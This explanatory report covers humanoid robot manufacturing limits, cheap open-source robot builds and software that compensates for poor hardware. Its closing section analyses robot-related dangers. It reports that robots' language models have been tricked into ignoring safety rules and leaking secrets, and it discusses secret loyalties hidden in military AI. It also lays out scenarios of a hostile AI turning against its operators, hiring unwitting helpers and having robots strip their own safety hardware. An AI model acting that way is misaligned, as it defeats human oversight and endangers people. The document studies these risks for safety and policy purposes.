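History provides some support for fast growth, at least at the slower of these rates. Denain and Rivière compared annual growth before and after governments suddenly needed large quantities of complicated goods:

| Case | Growth before | Growth after |
|---|---|---|
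| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times a year | 2.8 times a year |
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | About 1 (no growth) | 4.65 times |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1 (no growth) | 1.7 times |

In three cases of rapid industrial growth, output came nowhere near doubling every week. American fighter output doubled about every eight months during World War II, after car factories had switched to military production. Synthetic rubber output grew even faster, but the United States needed four years to build the industry from almost nothing. Humanoid robot output has recently been doubling at a similar pace in peacetime, though from a tiny base.

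### Machine tools, construction and minerals

Denain and Rivière also estimate what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work at the end of 2027. Building new factories would take much of 2028, after which precision reducers would be the main limit. They think the world could clearly make 1.5–3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and that 5–10 million is plausible if reducer production expands aggressively. For production to exceed 15 million, things would have to go unusually well, and the robots would probably need simpler hands. The wartime growth rates alone would give 10–30 million, so the delays lower the estimate substantially.

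The factories themselves would be a large undertaking for one company but a manageable one for a big economy. Making ten million humanoids a year would take about 20 plants the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building them would require around 40,000 construction workers, and running them would require 40,000 to 120,000 staff.

Minerals could become a harder limit at that scale. At Alden's figure of 2–4.5 kg of magnets per robot, building ten million humanoids a year would take 20,000–45,000 tonnes of magnets, about as much as went into all the electric cars sold in 2025. Robots could help build refineries, but new mines take almost 18 years to develop, so designers would probably have to turn to motors without rare earths first.

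AI engineers could shorten some delays more than others. They could redesign joints around scarce parts, tune machines faster and run many experiments at once. If they learned ten times as much from each robot, the effect would equal 3.3 extra doublings of cumulative production, which at 20% per doubling would cut costs by about half. This gain would happen once, and costs would then fall at the same rate per doubling as before. Reliability testing is harder to speed up. A gearbox rated for 10,000 hours has to run continuously for almost 14 months to reach that life. Engineers can overload samples to make them fail sooner, but they then have to show that the gears would fail in the same way under normal use.

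The two sides disagree less about factories than these forecasts suggest, because they describe different situations. AI Frontiers and Forethought treat human labour as the bottleneck and ask what happens once machines replace it. Denain and Rivière assume that people run the factories, and they leave out robots that build robots because these would matter only after many capable robots were already at work. The delays they describe therefore apply most strongly to the first few doublings, when robots still have to come from conventional factories and machine tools. Weekly doubling would be possible only later, in an industry that could make its own grinders in days.

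A breakthrough in robot software would therefore probably leave governments some time before humanoids became common. Denain and Rivière's figures suggest that new factories would take six to nine months to raise output much above its existing trend in China, and longer in most Western countries. This could happen sooner if companies had already built lines that they weren't fully using, as Tesla and Figure have. Governments would have much less time to prepare for drones, because manufacturers can increase drone output without first building special factories.

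## What can a small group build with open designs and cheap parts?

Factories limit how quickly humanoids can become common, but a group that wants one or two robots needs only parts, tools and time. Two open humanoids show roughly how much of each it needs. Builders of Berkeley Humanoid Lite print their own gearboxes, while builders of Arcadian buy finished actuators.

### Berkeley Humanoid Lite: printed gears

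Engineers at the University of California, Berkeley designed this robot for people without a machine shop. It is 0.8 m tall, weighs 16 kg and has 22 actuators and two simple grippers. Chi, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Demonstrating Berkeley Humanoid Lite*, price the parts at $4,312 in the United States and $3,236 in China. The actuators account for 81% of the US figure. The larger of the two types costs $188:

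| Part of the actuator | US cost |
|---|---|
| Drone motor | $129 |
| Bearings | $23 |
| Motor driver | $19 |
| Fasteners, cables and connectors | $10 |
| 3D-printed gears, shafts and housing | $4 |
| Position encoder | $3 |

A commercial robot's gearbox has to be made in a specialised factory, but this one is made from a few dollars' worth of plastic and some ordinary bearings. The gears are cycloidal because that shape spreads the load over many teeth and works despite the coarse resolution of a desktop 3D printer. They are printed in PLA, the usual plastic for hobby printing.

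Most bought parts arrive within a week, printing takes up to a week, and assembly takes about three days. Someone who prints while waiting for deliveries could therefore finish in under two weeks if nothing went wrong.

The gears perform well for their price, passing on about 90% of the motor's power in most conditions, though less at high torque and speed. Six actuators made on two printers performed similarly, so the result doesn't depend on one well-tuned printer.

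Precision is much worse. The largest backlash in six new actuators was 79 arcminutes (0.0229 radians), whereas a strain-wave drive has less than 1 arcminute. At the end of a half-metre arm, this slack lets the tip move 11 mm. The gears also flex, so a load of 10 N·m twists the joint by about 1.8°. A complete five-joint arm did better than these figures imply. When Chi and colleagues sent it to four targets 100 times each, its position had a standard deviation of 3.4 mm. Gravity probably helped by pressing the gear teeth to the same side each time.

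For the endurance test, one actuator swung a 0.5 kg weight on a half-metre arm every two seconds for 60 hours, or about 108,000 times. Its efficiency dipped and then recovered, and its backlash grew slightly. But holding that weight out horizontally takes only about 2.5 N·m, an eighth of the torque the engineers used to measure stiffness. The test also didn't include the shocks to a leg when its foot lands. It shows that printed gears can survive days of light work, which is enough for many experiments, but it gives little evidence about heavy use.

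Heat may be a bigger problem than wear. PLA softens at around 60 °C, and a motor under heavy load can get hotter than that. Chi and colleagues say they haven't studied this enough.

The finished robot walks using a policy trained entirely in simulation, and walking takes only 30% of the actuators' torque limit. A person controlling its arms remotely has used it to write with a marker, pack a box and solve a Rubik's Cube. The battery lasts about half an hour.

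### Arcadian: bought actuators

Arcadian, a robot from the University of Michigan, is big enough to reach a workbench. It stands 1.11 m tall at the shoulder, weighs 20 kg and has 19 powered joints. Shen, Ramos Salinas and colleagues (2026) put its cost at about $6,800 in *Arcadian*.

A larger robot puts more load on its legs, and most designers respond by machining metal parts. Arcadian's builders instead pause printing partway, lay an aluminium plate in the part and print over it. In a computer model, the plate made the shin 8.3 times as stiff and cut the peak stress in the plastic by 46%. A waterjet cuts the plates from flat sheet with a fine stream of water and grit. Shen and colleagues compare ten research humanoids, and Arcadian is one of four that need no custom parts from a computer-controlled milling machine or lathe.

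The team also bought Arcadian's actuators off the shelf, from the Chinese company Damiao. Each is a quasi-direct-drive unit with its own motor, gears, encoders and electronics. The strongest produces 40 N·m, and a printed 2.5:1 gear raises that to 100 N·m at the knee, before losses.

An open humanoid can therefore depend on one supplier for its most important part, the motors. A builder can print a replacement shin but has to buy a replacement motor from Damiao. Switching to another brand would require new mounts and new measurements, because Shen and colleagues tested each motor model's friction and inertia on a rig to make the simulated robot match the real one.

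The Berkeley robot reduces this dependence, but its builders still buy drone motors. Bethel, Christensen and colleagues (2026) say in *Securing the Robotics Supply Chain* that nobody currently winds humanoid actuator motors in the United States. For a small group, though, depending on a supplier is a problem only if the supplier won't sell. Damiao's units are ordinary catalogue products, and a group that couldn't get them could use printed gears and drone motors instead, with some loss of strength and precision.

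So far, Arcadian can do less than its size suggests. It has walked across a room, turned around and walked back. Its controller relied on motion-capture cameras around the room to measure the robot's speed and height, so the same controller wouldn't work outdoors. Shen and colleagues describe the walking as "not yet perfect". The robot has no hands, and an operator wearing a virtual-reality headset has used its arms to push boxes. A simulated Arcadian carried boxes of up to 2.1 kg to a rack in all 60 trials, but the physical robot hasn't done this yet. Its shoulder actuators peak at 7 N·m, which would hold only 1.4 kg at the end of a half-metre arm even if the arm weighed nothing.

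### Smaller robots, hands and arms

A walking robot can cost far less than either of these. *PhoneBot* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a 48 cm biped that costs about $400 plus a smartphone, which serves as its camera, balance sensor and main computer. Prepaid phones costing $50–80 were fast enough. The robot has 13 servos (small motors with built-in gears and position control) at $23.90 each. It can walk, follow a person and get up after a fall, but it has no arms and learned to walk only on flat ground.

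Open designs save the most money on hands. The Ruka-v2 hand costs under $1,500 in materials (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026, *Ruka-v2*), and the Orcahand about $3,000 (Capuano, Eberlein and colleagues, 2026, *orca*). Both papers give a price of around $50,000 for the commercial Sharpa hand. The open hands have motors in the forearm that pull the fingers with cords, which keeps the fingers slim without tiny gearboxes.

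Ruka-v2 can hold about 1.2 kg for 15–20 seconds, depending on which joint carries the load. Its joints miss their commanded angles by 8.3° on average, but remote operators could still use it to pick up a pen and open a book. It ran for five hours without overheating.

There is much less evidence that the cheap hands are durable. The Orcahand opened and closed about 3,500 times in five hours without a failure. Liu and colleagues list it at over 10,000 cycles and the Sharpa at over 2.5 million. A hand that closes every ten seconds for 16 hours a day would reach 10,000 cycles in under two days and 2.5 million in about 14 months. Both cycle counts are minimums, so the Orcahand may last much longer than 10,000 cycles.

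The SO-101, at €225, is the cheapest widely used robot arm design. *Benchmarking Vision-Language-Action Models on SO-101* (2026) lists its weaknesses as backlash, delay, jitter, low payload and limited repeatability. The arm can still grasp, sort, pack and insert objects on a table.

### Building or buying

Hou and colleagues give the prices below for the smaller robots, except the Berkeley robot, and Bethel and colleagues give the price of the G1.

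| Robot | Price | What the buyer gets | Height |
|---|---|---|---|
| PhoneBot | About $400 plus a phone | Parts | 0.48 m |
| HighTorque Mini Pi | $3,500 | Finished robot | 0.52 m |
| Berkeley Humanoid Lite | $4,312 | Parts | 0.80 m |
| ToddlerBot | $6,000 | Parts | 0.56 m |
| Arcadian | About $6,800 | Parts | 1.11 m |
| Unitree G1 | About $13,500 | Finished robot | About 1.3 m |
| ROBOTIS OP3 | $13,800 | Finished robot | 0.51 m |

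A G1 costs about $6,700 more than Arcadian's parts. If a builder's time is worth $50 an hour, that difference pays for 134 hours, or a little over three weeks of full-time work. A first build could easily take that long with debugging, and the robot would be weaker. For most people who just want a working humanoid, buying one makes more sense.

Bethel and colleagues report that 74% of Unitree's humanoid sales go to universities, research institutions and individual developers, who are probably better able than most to build their own robots but buy them instead. They also compare prices for four-legged robots. Boston Dynamics' Spot went on sale in 2020 for $74,500, while the price of Unitree's fell from $45,000 to under $2,000 in six years.

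People who build a robot instead of buying one mostly want to be able to change or repair it. Chi and colleagues say that Unitree's closed design makes both harder. Shen and colleagues say that import restrictions can also limit what American laboratories may buy. Building a robot also avoids dealing with a robot seller, which could matter to someone who expects to be refused.

The gap is much wider when the comparison is with an industrial machine:

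| | Open build | Industrial machine |
|---|---|---|
| Payload | About 1.2 kg (Ruka-v2 hand) | Several kilograms for a small arm |
| Precision | 3.4 mm (Berkeley arm) | Usually a few hundredths of a millimetre |
| Endurance | About 30 minutes per charge (Berkeley robot) | Unlimited for an arm on mains power |
| Life | 60 hours in a light test of one actuator | 50,000–62,000 hours between failures |

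The industrial failure rate is humanoid.guide's estimate for mature robots. The 60-hour figure is the length of a test the actuator passed, so the actual difference in lifespan is unknown. But a factory couldn't plan around a machine with so little evidence of its durability. A cheap arm costs about a hundredth as much as a factory arm and is about a hundred times less precise, so it can pick up a cup but can't fit bearings.

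### How software copes with slack, friction and weak sensors

Better software could narrow this gap. A traditional factory arm moves to stored coordinates, often without visual feedback, so slack in its gears becomes an error at the tool. A learned policy can use camera images to keep correcting the arm's position, so a 3 mm error matters only if it remains when the gripper closes.

ALOHA showed in 2023 that a pair of inexpensive arms could learn to slot in a battery and open a small condiment cup, with success rates of 80–90% after about ten minutes of demonstrations. The demonstrations came from the same imprecise arms, so they already included the operator's corrections for the arms' errors.

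Policies trained in simulation need a different method, because habits learned on a perfect simulated robot fail on an imprecise real one. *Mechanical Intelligence-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning for Humanoids with Parallel Actuation* (2025) found that humanoid policies were brittle on the real robot if the simulation left out backlash. Engineers therefore vary the simulated faults from one run to the next. For PhoneBot, Hou and colleagues randomly set the backlash between 0.02 and 0.1 radians (about 1° to 6°) and the motors' peak torque between 75% and 110% of its normal value. A policy that walks under all these conditions has a good chance of walking on a real robot whose exact faults are unknown. The Berkeley robot's printed gears, when new, would be near the low end of that backlash range.

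Some faults are simple enough to measure and subtract. Home-built SO-101 arms differ because each servo starts from a slightly different zero position. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) corrects for this with a short calibration, so one policy can run on any of them.

Weak sensors are harder to work around. Weddington, Ölveczky and Baccus (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, used a $300 four-legged robot with $8 servos, whereas research robots often use motors that cost $200–500 each. The cheap servos respond 76 milliseconds late and report only their position. Software has to calculate speed from successive positions, and the result is so noisy that the robot walks better without it.

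The team therefore gave the policy a memory and mostly stopped using the joint sensors. A small network, trained on recordings of the real servos, predicts where each joint should be, and the policy treats those predictions as measurements. Only 6 of the policy's 60 inputs come from real sensors, which measure how the body is tilting and turning. The policy developed a steady internal rhythm, much as an animal's spinal cord does, and the robot walked in every commanded direction with a slight drift. In simulation, the rhythm continued even with another 320 milliseconds of delay.

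### Learning from the robot's own errors

Software can also adapt to a particular machine while the machine is running. In *Taming VLAs under Robot Execution Errors*, Lee, Baek and colleagues (2026) compared each movement a policy commanded with the movement the arm made. If the arm fell 2 mm short, the software trained the policy to command about 2 mm more in that situation. This training needs only the arm's own position readings, with no human labels.

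They tried it on two AgileX Piper arms, one new and one a year old, with three tasks that involved moving a bowl and one that involved opening a drawer. They also simulated several kinds of wear and load. These are the success rates with π0.5 as the underlying policy:

| Condition | Without adaptation | With adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Real arm, new | 43% | 76% |
| Real arm, one year old | 43% | 74% |
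| Simulated arm, no added faults | 97% | 96% |
| Simulated heavy load | 44% | 57% |
| Simulated gear wear | 33% | 42% |
| Simulated gear and bearing wear | 30% | 39% |

The real arms improved by more than 30 percentage points with no change to the hardware, strong evidence that software can compensate for imperfect mechanics. The new arm followed commands almost as badly as the old one, so most of the error came from the design rather than wear.

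The results were much less encouraging in simulation, where the policy lost 64 points to gear wear and adaptation recovered only 9 of them. The simulated wear may have been more severe than any in the real arms. Another possible reason is that friction and backlash depend on which way the joint last moved and how fast, so the policy can't learn a single correction. A cruder method, which subtracted the last error from the next command, lowered the average success of an older policy, π0, from 42% to 24%.

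Friction also reduced success more than backlash (slack) did. With π0, success fell from 91% to 37% when Lee and colleagues added only friction, and to 68% when they added only backlash. That ranking depends on how much of each they added. A plausible reason for it is that a joint with high static friction doesn't move until the command is large enough, and then it may move too far, so small corrections fail.

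*AhaRobot* (2025) addresses both problems with hardware and software. Each joint has two cheap motors that push against each other to take up the slack, and the controller adds a rapid vibration to overcome static friction. This compensates for poor gears without precision parts, but it requires twice as many motors.

Control policies can also learn to rely more on a robot's healthier joints. *Joint-Health-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Robust Robot Control Under Actuator Degradation* (2026) raised the success rate of a Panda arm with degraded joints by 11–12 percentage points. With many joints degraded, the two-legged robot Cassie scored 40.50 using this method and 3.94 using the ordinary controller, though this tenfold difference mostly reflects how badly the ordinary controller failed.

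### Heat and battery energy

Legged robots often stop because a motor overheats before the battery runs out. A gait that overloads one joint can shut down the whole robot while the other motors are still cool.

It's hard to train a policy to avoid overheating a robot's motors because they take tens of minutes to heat up, while a training episode lasts a few seconds. In *From Temperature-Limited to Battery-Limited Legged Locomotion*, Ségas, Opra and colleagues (2026) solved this problem with a thermal model of the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot. The model predicts each motor's eventual temperature from about a second of walking. During training, they penalised the policy for the highest predicted temperatures. The policy learned to walk on straighter legs, which takes less torque at the knees.

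Carrying a 5 kg load at 1 m/s, a robot running an ordinary learned policy overheated after 19 minutes. With a heat-aware policy, it walked for 174 minutes, until the battery ran out. On a factory circuit with stairs and no load, the heat-aware policy increased the robot's distance from 25 laps to 47.

A typical owner would see less than the ninefold gain, because the 19-minute policy walked in a crouch that was especially hard on the motors. Unitree's own controller lasted about two hours without a load. Other teams have also found large gains. In *Learning Thermal-Aware Locomotion Policies for an Electrically-Actuated Quadruped Robot*, Qian, Wan and colleagues (2026) extended a Unitree A1's run time with a 3 kg load from about 7 minutes to over 27.

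Results outside the laboratory are more mixed. In *Long-Distance Real-World Navigation of the Legged-Wheeled Robot Go2-W*, Matsuzawa, Irie and colleagues (2026) trained a policy that kept the robot's hottest motor near 60 °C on flat ground. With the manufacturer's controller, the robot overheated there after 34 minutes. On an outdoor course, the robot still overheated twice with the new policy, after 36 and 26 minutes, in one case after its wheels got tangled with another robot's.

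The Go2 results also show roughly how much further software could go. The heat-aware policy drew 142 W, so in 174 minutes it used about 412 Wh. The ordinary policy drew 244 W and would have emptied the same battery in about 101 minutes even with perfect cooling. Software therefore raised the battery limit as well as the heat limit. But the robot's electronics use 44 W even when it rests, so no gait could make that battery last longer than:

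412 Wh ÷ 44 W ≈ 9.4 hours

A real gait would fall well short of this, because walking always takes some power.

### Limits that software can't remove

Torque is the simplest of these limits. PhoneBot's servos stall at 1.4 N·m. The robot first learned to limp, with one leg carrying most of the load. Hou and colleagues then trained it on mirror images of its own steps, which cut the difference in torque between the legs from 21% to 3% in simulation. The training makes better use of the available torque without increasing it, and they still name weak servos as the limit on payload and fast movement.

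The four-legged robot's $8 servos also limit its speed, and a better policy can't raise that limit. The servos follow commands poorly above about 3 cycles per second, so the robot steps 2.8 times per second, compared with 5.3 in simulation.

An arm needs six independent joints to place its gripper at any point and any angle, and the SO-101 has five. In *CaPtain* (2026), most of the arm's physical failures came from this limitation and from small errors in calibrating the camera to the arm. The software could recognise an impossible movement and try another, but the arm still couldn't make some grasps.

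Software can slow wear by commanding less torque, which probably helps plastic gears a lot, but it can't restore a worn tooth. Once a gear breaks, the joint is useless until someone replaces the gear.

Researchers still largely don't know how bad a part can be before software can no longer compensate for it. In October 2026, Bethel and colleagues wrote that nobody has systematically mapped how much backlash, uneven torque or sensor degradation a robot's control software can handle before performance suffers. They are academics asking for federal research money, which gives them a reason to point out gaps, but the experiments above fit their description. Each covers a few faults on one or two machines. Lee and colleagues come closest to a map, but they simulated a single arm at fault levels they chose.

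How much backlash a robot can tolerate matters for supply as well as for hobbyists. Bethel and colleagues suspect that some specifications reflect one supplier's design rather than what the robot needs. If a humanoid could do its job with ten times the usual backlash, many ordinary gear makers could supply the gears, and precision reducers would be less of a bottleneck. Robot makers would still depend on the specialised factories if performance collapsed at twice the usual backlash. Engineers could measure this tolerance on existing robots by loosening one joint at a time.

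### What AI help changes for builders

A parts list is useful only to someone who can assemble the parts. The three-day assembly time for the Berkeley robot is presumably for someone with some experience with wiring and motor controllers, and a beginner would take longer.

Designers have turned much of this skill into instructions. Arcadian's online guide lists the fasteners for each step, and its print files come with tuned settings. Because a waterjet leaves a slight taper in holes, its developers advise cutting them too small and then finishing them with a reamer. Builders can ask other questions on a chat server.

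AI systems can answer such questions at any hour, and they are strongest on the parts of the job done on a computer. For example, Lee and colleagues used generative AI to write and debug code for their experiments. Configuring motor drivers, adapting a design file and working out why a simulated robot falls over are similar tasks. AI has probably made this part of the job much easier.

An AI assistant likely helps less at the workbench. It can explain how tight a bearing should be, but the builder has to notice that it feels wrong. Photographs help more with a misplaced cable than with a cracked solder joint or a gear that binds only under load. A trial could measure the effect by giving beginners identical kits, letting half use an AI assistant, and counting how many robots in each group walked after a month.

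For now, AI probably helps people who buy robots more than people who build them. Someone who buys a finished G1 doesn't have to fit bearings, and most of the remaining work is software.

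## Which dangers depend on the supply of robots?

Someone who wants to do harm with robots can build them, buy them or take over other people's. Taking over existing robots doesn't depend on new supply. For an attacker who builds or buys, the number needed ranges from a single drone to tens of millions of general-purpose machines. A shortage of precision gears could therefore delay some dangers for years without affecting others.

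Researchers mostly worry about five dangers: a few people attacking with small drones, an attacker hijacking robots already in use, a ruler replacing soldiers and police with machines, an AI system turning against the people who run it, and an economy that no longer needs human labour.

### A few people with small drones

A small group needs only a few machines to do harm, and they can be simple, because a person on the ground can fly an ordinary consumer drone. *Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the US research organisation RAND, warns that criminals could use drones to stalk people. Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson, who are starting a robot safety laboratory, list terrorism with civilian drones among the large-scale risks of AI that acts in the physical world.

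Criminals already use drones. DroneXL (2026), a drone news site, reports that the Mexican cartel CJNG has both drones and AI tools, and treats this as a precedent for AI-controlled swarms. That inference is weak, because a gang can have both without having a swarm. The cartel is also rich, so its example is weak evidence of what three people with ordinary savings could do.

Limits on humanoid production hardly affect the danger of a small group attacking with drones. A small drone's propellers usually sit directly on its motor shafts, so it needs no strain-wave drives or roller screws. Its battery limits the harm it can do, but not who can get one. A parts shortage would affect armies long before it affected a group that needs five drones. The group would probably find it harder to obtain a weapon, which laws already restrict, or to prepare without the police noticing, than to get the drones.

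Software might matter more here than hardware. With a program that controlled several drones at once, a group would need fewer trained pilots, so there would be fewer accomplices who could back out or inform on the others.

### Hijacking robots already in use

Vermeer and colleagues worry more about an attacker taking over robots that other people own. They argue that one hack or software update could put millions of robots under the control of an adversary with artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI that can do any intellectual task a human can. The attacker wouldn't need to build the robots, because customers would already have bought them and put them in homes, streets and warehouses.

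The possible damage depends on the attacker. An individual might use a hijacked robot to extort money or assault someone from a distance. An organised group might do this repeatedly, as a campaign of terror. A hostile state, or an out-of-control AI system, might take over enough vehicles, drones and other robots to cripple a major port. The paper does not cover robots that a state builds for its own wars.

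Many robots are already in use, but very few of them are humanoid. Vermeer and colleagues count self-driving vehicles, drones, and household and business robots, and cite an ABI Research forecast of 2.8 million mobile-robot shipments by 2030. Companies made only about 54,000 humanoids between the start of 2025 and September 2026. Even if the world had only two million robots, those humanoids would be under 3% of them.

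The type of robot matters as much as the number. A hijacked robot vacuum can do far less damage than a hijacked humanoid, so Vermeer and colleagues recommend specialised robots with no more strength, speed or movement than their job requires. In their worst case, the robots move freely, have dexterous hands and carry enough computing power to run an AGI model. A robot may not need that computing power on board, because it can get its commands from a computer elsewhere, but then the attacker has to keep a connection open, and the owner may be able to cut it.

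Researchers have found security weaknesses in robots that people can already buy. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) reviews experiments on commercial four-legged robots and driving assistants. People can sometimes trick the language models inside these machines into ignoring their safety rules, which makes the machines vulnerable too. Commercial robots have also revealed confidential information when given simple prompts. Alt and colleagues describe trials in which misleading text in a robot's surroundings got past its safeguards, even when the lighting, distance and viewing angle changed.

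Fooling one robot is much easier than commanding thousands. A mass takeover would probably need a flaw that many robots share, or control of a manufacturer's updates. Past attacks on other computer-controlled equipment give some idea of the likely damage. Understanding AI's *The AI safety debate is focusing on the wrong threats* lists three major ones:

- In 2010, a computer worm slowed Iran's uranium enrichment.
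- In 2015, hackers cut power to about 200,000 Ukrainians for a few hours.
- In 2021, a ransomware attack shut down a major US fuel pipeline for a few days.

The 2023 essay argues from this record that such attacks would still be only a nuisance if they became 100 times as common and 10 times as damaging. That seems too optimistic, because for the Ukrainian case alone it would mean 100 blackouts affecting two million people each. Ukrainian workers restored the power quickly by bypassing the computers, but Vermeer and colleagues warn that there may be too few trained people left to do this if robots have taken over many repair jobs by the time of an attack.

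Limiting humanoid production would slow the growth of the most dangerous part of the installed base, but it would not change existing robots. The main obstacle for an attacker is the robots' security, which manufacturers can improve. For example, Vermeer and colleagues suggest that robots accept updates only while plugged into an authorised charging station.

Security measures can conflict with the need to stop a robot quickly. Alt and colleagues note that shutting down a fleet may mean sending people to many warehouses, hospitals and homes, while keeping every robot permanently online creates its own security risk. Vermeer and colleagues propose an encrypted channel that only authorised people can use to control a robot. This would help with both problems as long as nobody broke into the channel. Measures like this apply to hardware, but they don't depend on robots being scarce.

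### Machines in place of soldiers and police

Even dictators need people to carry out their orders, and Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that people's ability to refuse has been a crucial check on power throughout history. If machines replaced soldiers and obeyed one person, that person could stage a coup without winning anyone over. Alt and colleagues likewise think the number of people who have to agree to a coup could fall from thousands to a few senior decision-makers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, fears that too few "fingers on the button" could control a drone army.

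A coup may not take many machines. Forethought says there were over 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010, and that a few battalions have been enough when they could keep other forces from intervening. Three battalions of 800 soldiers would total 2,400, and by September 2026 AgiBot alone had built more than eight times that many robots. Humanoids can't carry out a coup today because they are too unreliable and unskilled, not because there are too few of them. Perlo and colleagues also noted in 2025 that armies didn't yet widely use fully autonomous robots in combat.

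Controlling a whole country would take far more robots. At 300 police per 100,000 people, a country of 50 million has 150,000 officers. Replacing each of them with one humanoid would take more than two years of world output at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. If 50,000 of those robots were working at any time, 240 to 600 would break down every day at the failure rates that humanoid.guide estimates. Repair crews would have to fix them, and those crews can refuse orders too. Limits on production and reliability therefore offer some protection against this danger while they last.

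A ruler could use drones instead. Business Today (2026) reports a warning from Amodei that a single leader could theoretically control 10 million autonomous drones. SiliconANGLE (2026) quotes an even larger figure from Amodei's essay, a swarm of "millions or billions". Ten million drones with 100 Wh batteries would need:

10,000,000 × 0.1 kWh = 1,000,000 kWh, or 1 GWh

That is 0.025% of the lithium-ion cells the world's factories can make in a year. A country cut off from Chinese suppliers might still struggle to get parts, but limits on humanoid gears and screws wouldn't make much difference. Drones can watch and kill, but a regime would still need people or ground robots to search buildings and make arrests.

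Supply rules also have a weakness in this case because governments enforce them. A head of state who wanted loyal machines could order them through the military budget and approve any licence needed. Foreign suppliers could refuse to sell, but that wouldn't stop a country with its own factories.

Forethought describes several routes to a coup with military AI. A leader could demand machines that obey them personally, a developer could hide a secret loyalty in the software, or a hacker could seize control. All three start with machines that the army has already bought, so a shortage helps only if it keeps the army from buying them. Someone could also build a private force in secret. Supply limits matter most for this route, because building such a force is currently slow and takes many people.

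A power grab may not need robots. Forethought also describes leaders who use AI for surveillance, propaganda and legal manoeuvres until nobody can remove them. Its proposed safeguards mostly concern control of AI systems. For instance, it recommends that no single person be able to command enough military AI systems to stage a coup, and that armies buy these systems from more than one provider.

### Would a hostile AI need robots?

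An AI system might also pursue its own goals against its operators' wishes. Amodei calls an AI's lack of a body the best possible argument against a takeover, but gives three replies. The AI could seize existing machines such as self-driving cars. It could speed up robotics research or build its own fleet of robots. And it may not need a physical presence, since people already do plenty of work for others they have never met.

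Understanding AI takes the opposite view. The physicist Leo Szilard realised in 1939 that an atomic bomb was possible, but building one took a government and tens of thousands of people, and President Truman decided how to use it. An AI with a clever weapon design would also depend on other people. It might trick some of them into sending money, but according to the essay, it probably could not inspire helpers to keep a plot secret from friends and family for months or years. And if it killed everyone, nobody would be left to repair the power lines, networks and servers it runs on.

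The argument about secrecy seems weaker than the one about repairs. Most workers on the atomic bomb project didn't know what they were building. An AI system with money could similarly hire people for ordinary-looking jobs without telling them the purpose, so it wouldn't need their loyalty.

The argument about repairs is harder to rebut if the AI has to survive without people. The Sociable summarises a RAND report that lists four things an AI would need to cause human extinction: the aim of doing so, access to key physical systems, the ability to survive without human maintainers, and the ability to persuade or deceive people. A RAND scientist argues in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that extinction would be harder to cause than many people believe.

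*AI-kills-everyone scenarios require robotic infrastructure, but not necessarily nanotech* reaches a similar conclusion about robots, predicting that the AI would need humanoids, mainly to operate machinery designed for people. Its rough guess is that building this infrastructure might take around a year, with chip factories as the main difficulty, and that the AI would be most vulnerable to attack during that time. That looks very short, because Denain and Rivière expect ordinary robot factories alone to take most of a year, before any attempt to replace the chip industry.

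But an AI doesn't have to outlive humanity to take power. It could leave people in their jobs and pay or threaten them, as human rulers do. An AI that didn't care about its own survival wouldn't need anyone to maintain its hardware. The two sides are partly arguing about different outcomes. An AI that wanted to replace humanity would need robots or some other way to maintain its hardware, but it might do great harm or control a government without robots.

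Robots may also be plentiful before anything goes wrong. In the talk *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano describes the route to catastrophe he considers most likely. In it, companies have already put AI systems in charge of factories, warehouses and data centres, and of designing and operating robots. A hostile AI would then have robots to do its physical work from the start. Alt and colleagues add that robots able to repair and build other robots could remove their own safety hardware.

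Slower production of humanoid robots would keep people essential for longer. This is a safeguard against a takeover that dispenses with humans, but it does little to stop an AI that works through hired people or hacked computers.

### An economy that doesn't need workers

People could also lose power gradually, without any attack. AI Frontiers argues that governments have had to answer to their citizens partly because they need them as taxpayers and soldiers. If machines did all the work, rulers could ignore the public, as some already can in countries that depend on oil revenue. Perlo and colleagues expect employers to depend less on workers and customers to depend more on robot owners.

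Alt and colleagues emphasise how hard this would be to undo. Workers would lose the practical knowledge needed to run things themselves, and companies would redesign buildings around machines. They compare the problem to the one facing planners who are now trying to reverse decades of building cities for cars.

Of the five dangers, this one needs the most robots. Suppose robots worked at human speed, never stopped, and replaced 100 million people who each work 40 hours of the week's 168:

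robots needed = 100 million × 40 ÷ 168 ≈ 24 million

Denain and Rivière think the world could clearly reach a range of annual production by the end of 2030, with 3 million robots at the top. At that rate, production would take eight years even if no robots wore out. In practice, simpler machines would do many of the jobs, and robots would eventually help build more robots. But the need for precision gears and machine tools would clearly slow production.

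AI Frontiers says that hardware isn't the bottleneck, because factory arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century and lacked only intelligence. Yet in its own model, machine tools are scarce at first and electricity generation takes about four years to double, although robot production still reaches tens of millions within a few years. Its claim therefore makes most sense as a prediction that hardware can't hold back growth for long.

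The profits from robots would make a limit on their production hard to maintain. AI Frontiers estimates that a $30,000 robot working around the clock would pay for itself in six weeks if it replaced labour costing $30 an hour. At half the speed and 12 hours a day, it would still take only 24 weeks, not counting power and repairs. AI Frontiers expects that if one country banned such robots, factories would move to another.

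A robot shortage would protect only physical work. Software can replace office workers without robots, and governments also depend on office workers' taxes. But workers might keep some bargaining power even if machines did nearly everything. AI Frontiers calculates that if people still had to do one task in 20, output could grow 20-fold before the economy needed more workers. Although it treats those remaining tasks as a minor obstacle to growth, production would stop without the people who do them, so they could still strike until those tasks were automated.

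### Delay and prevention

Limits on supply mostly buy time. In 2023, Understanding AI predicted that an AI takeover would take decades, leaving "plenty of time to change course". Humanoid shipments, however, now double roughly every eight months. If that continued, and a restriction lowered output without changing its growth rate, the delay would be:

delay = doubling time × log₂(normal output ÷ restricted output)

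If output doubles every eight months, a rule that permanently halved it would delay reaching any given level of output by only eight months. A 90% cut would delay it by 8 × log₂ 10, or about 27 months.

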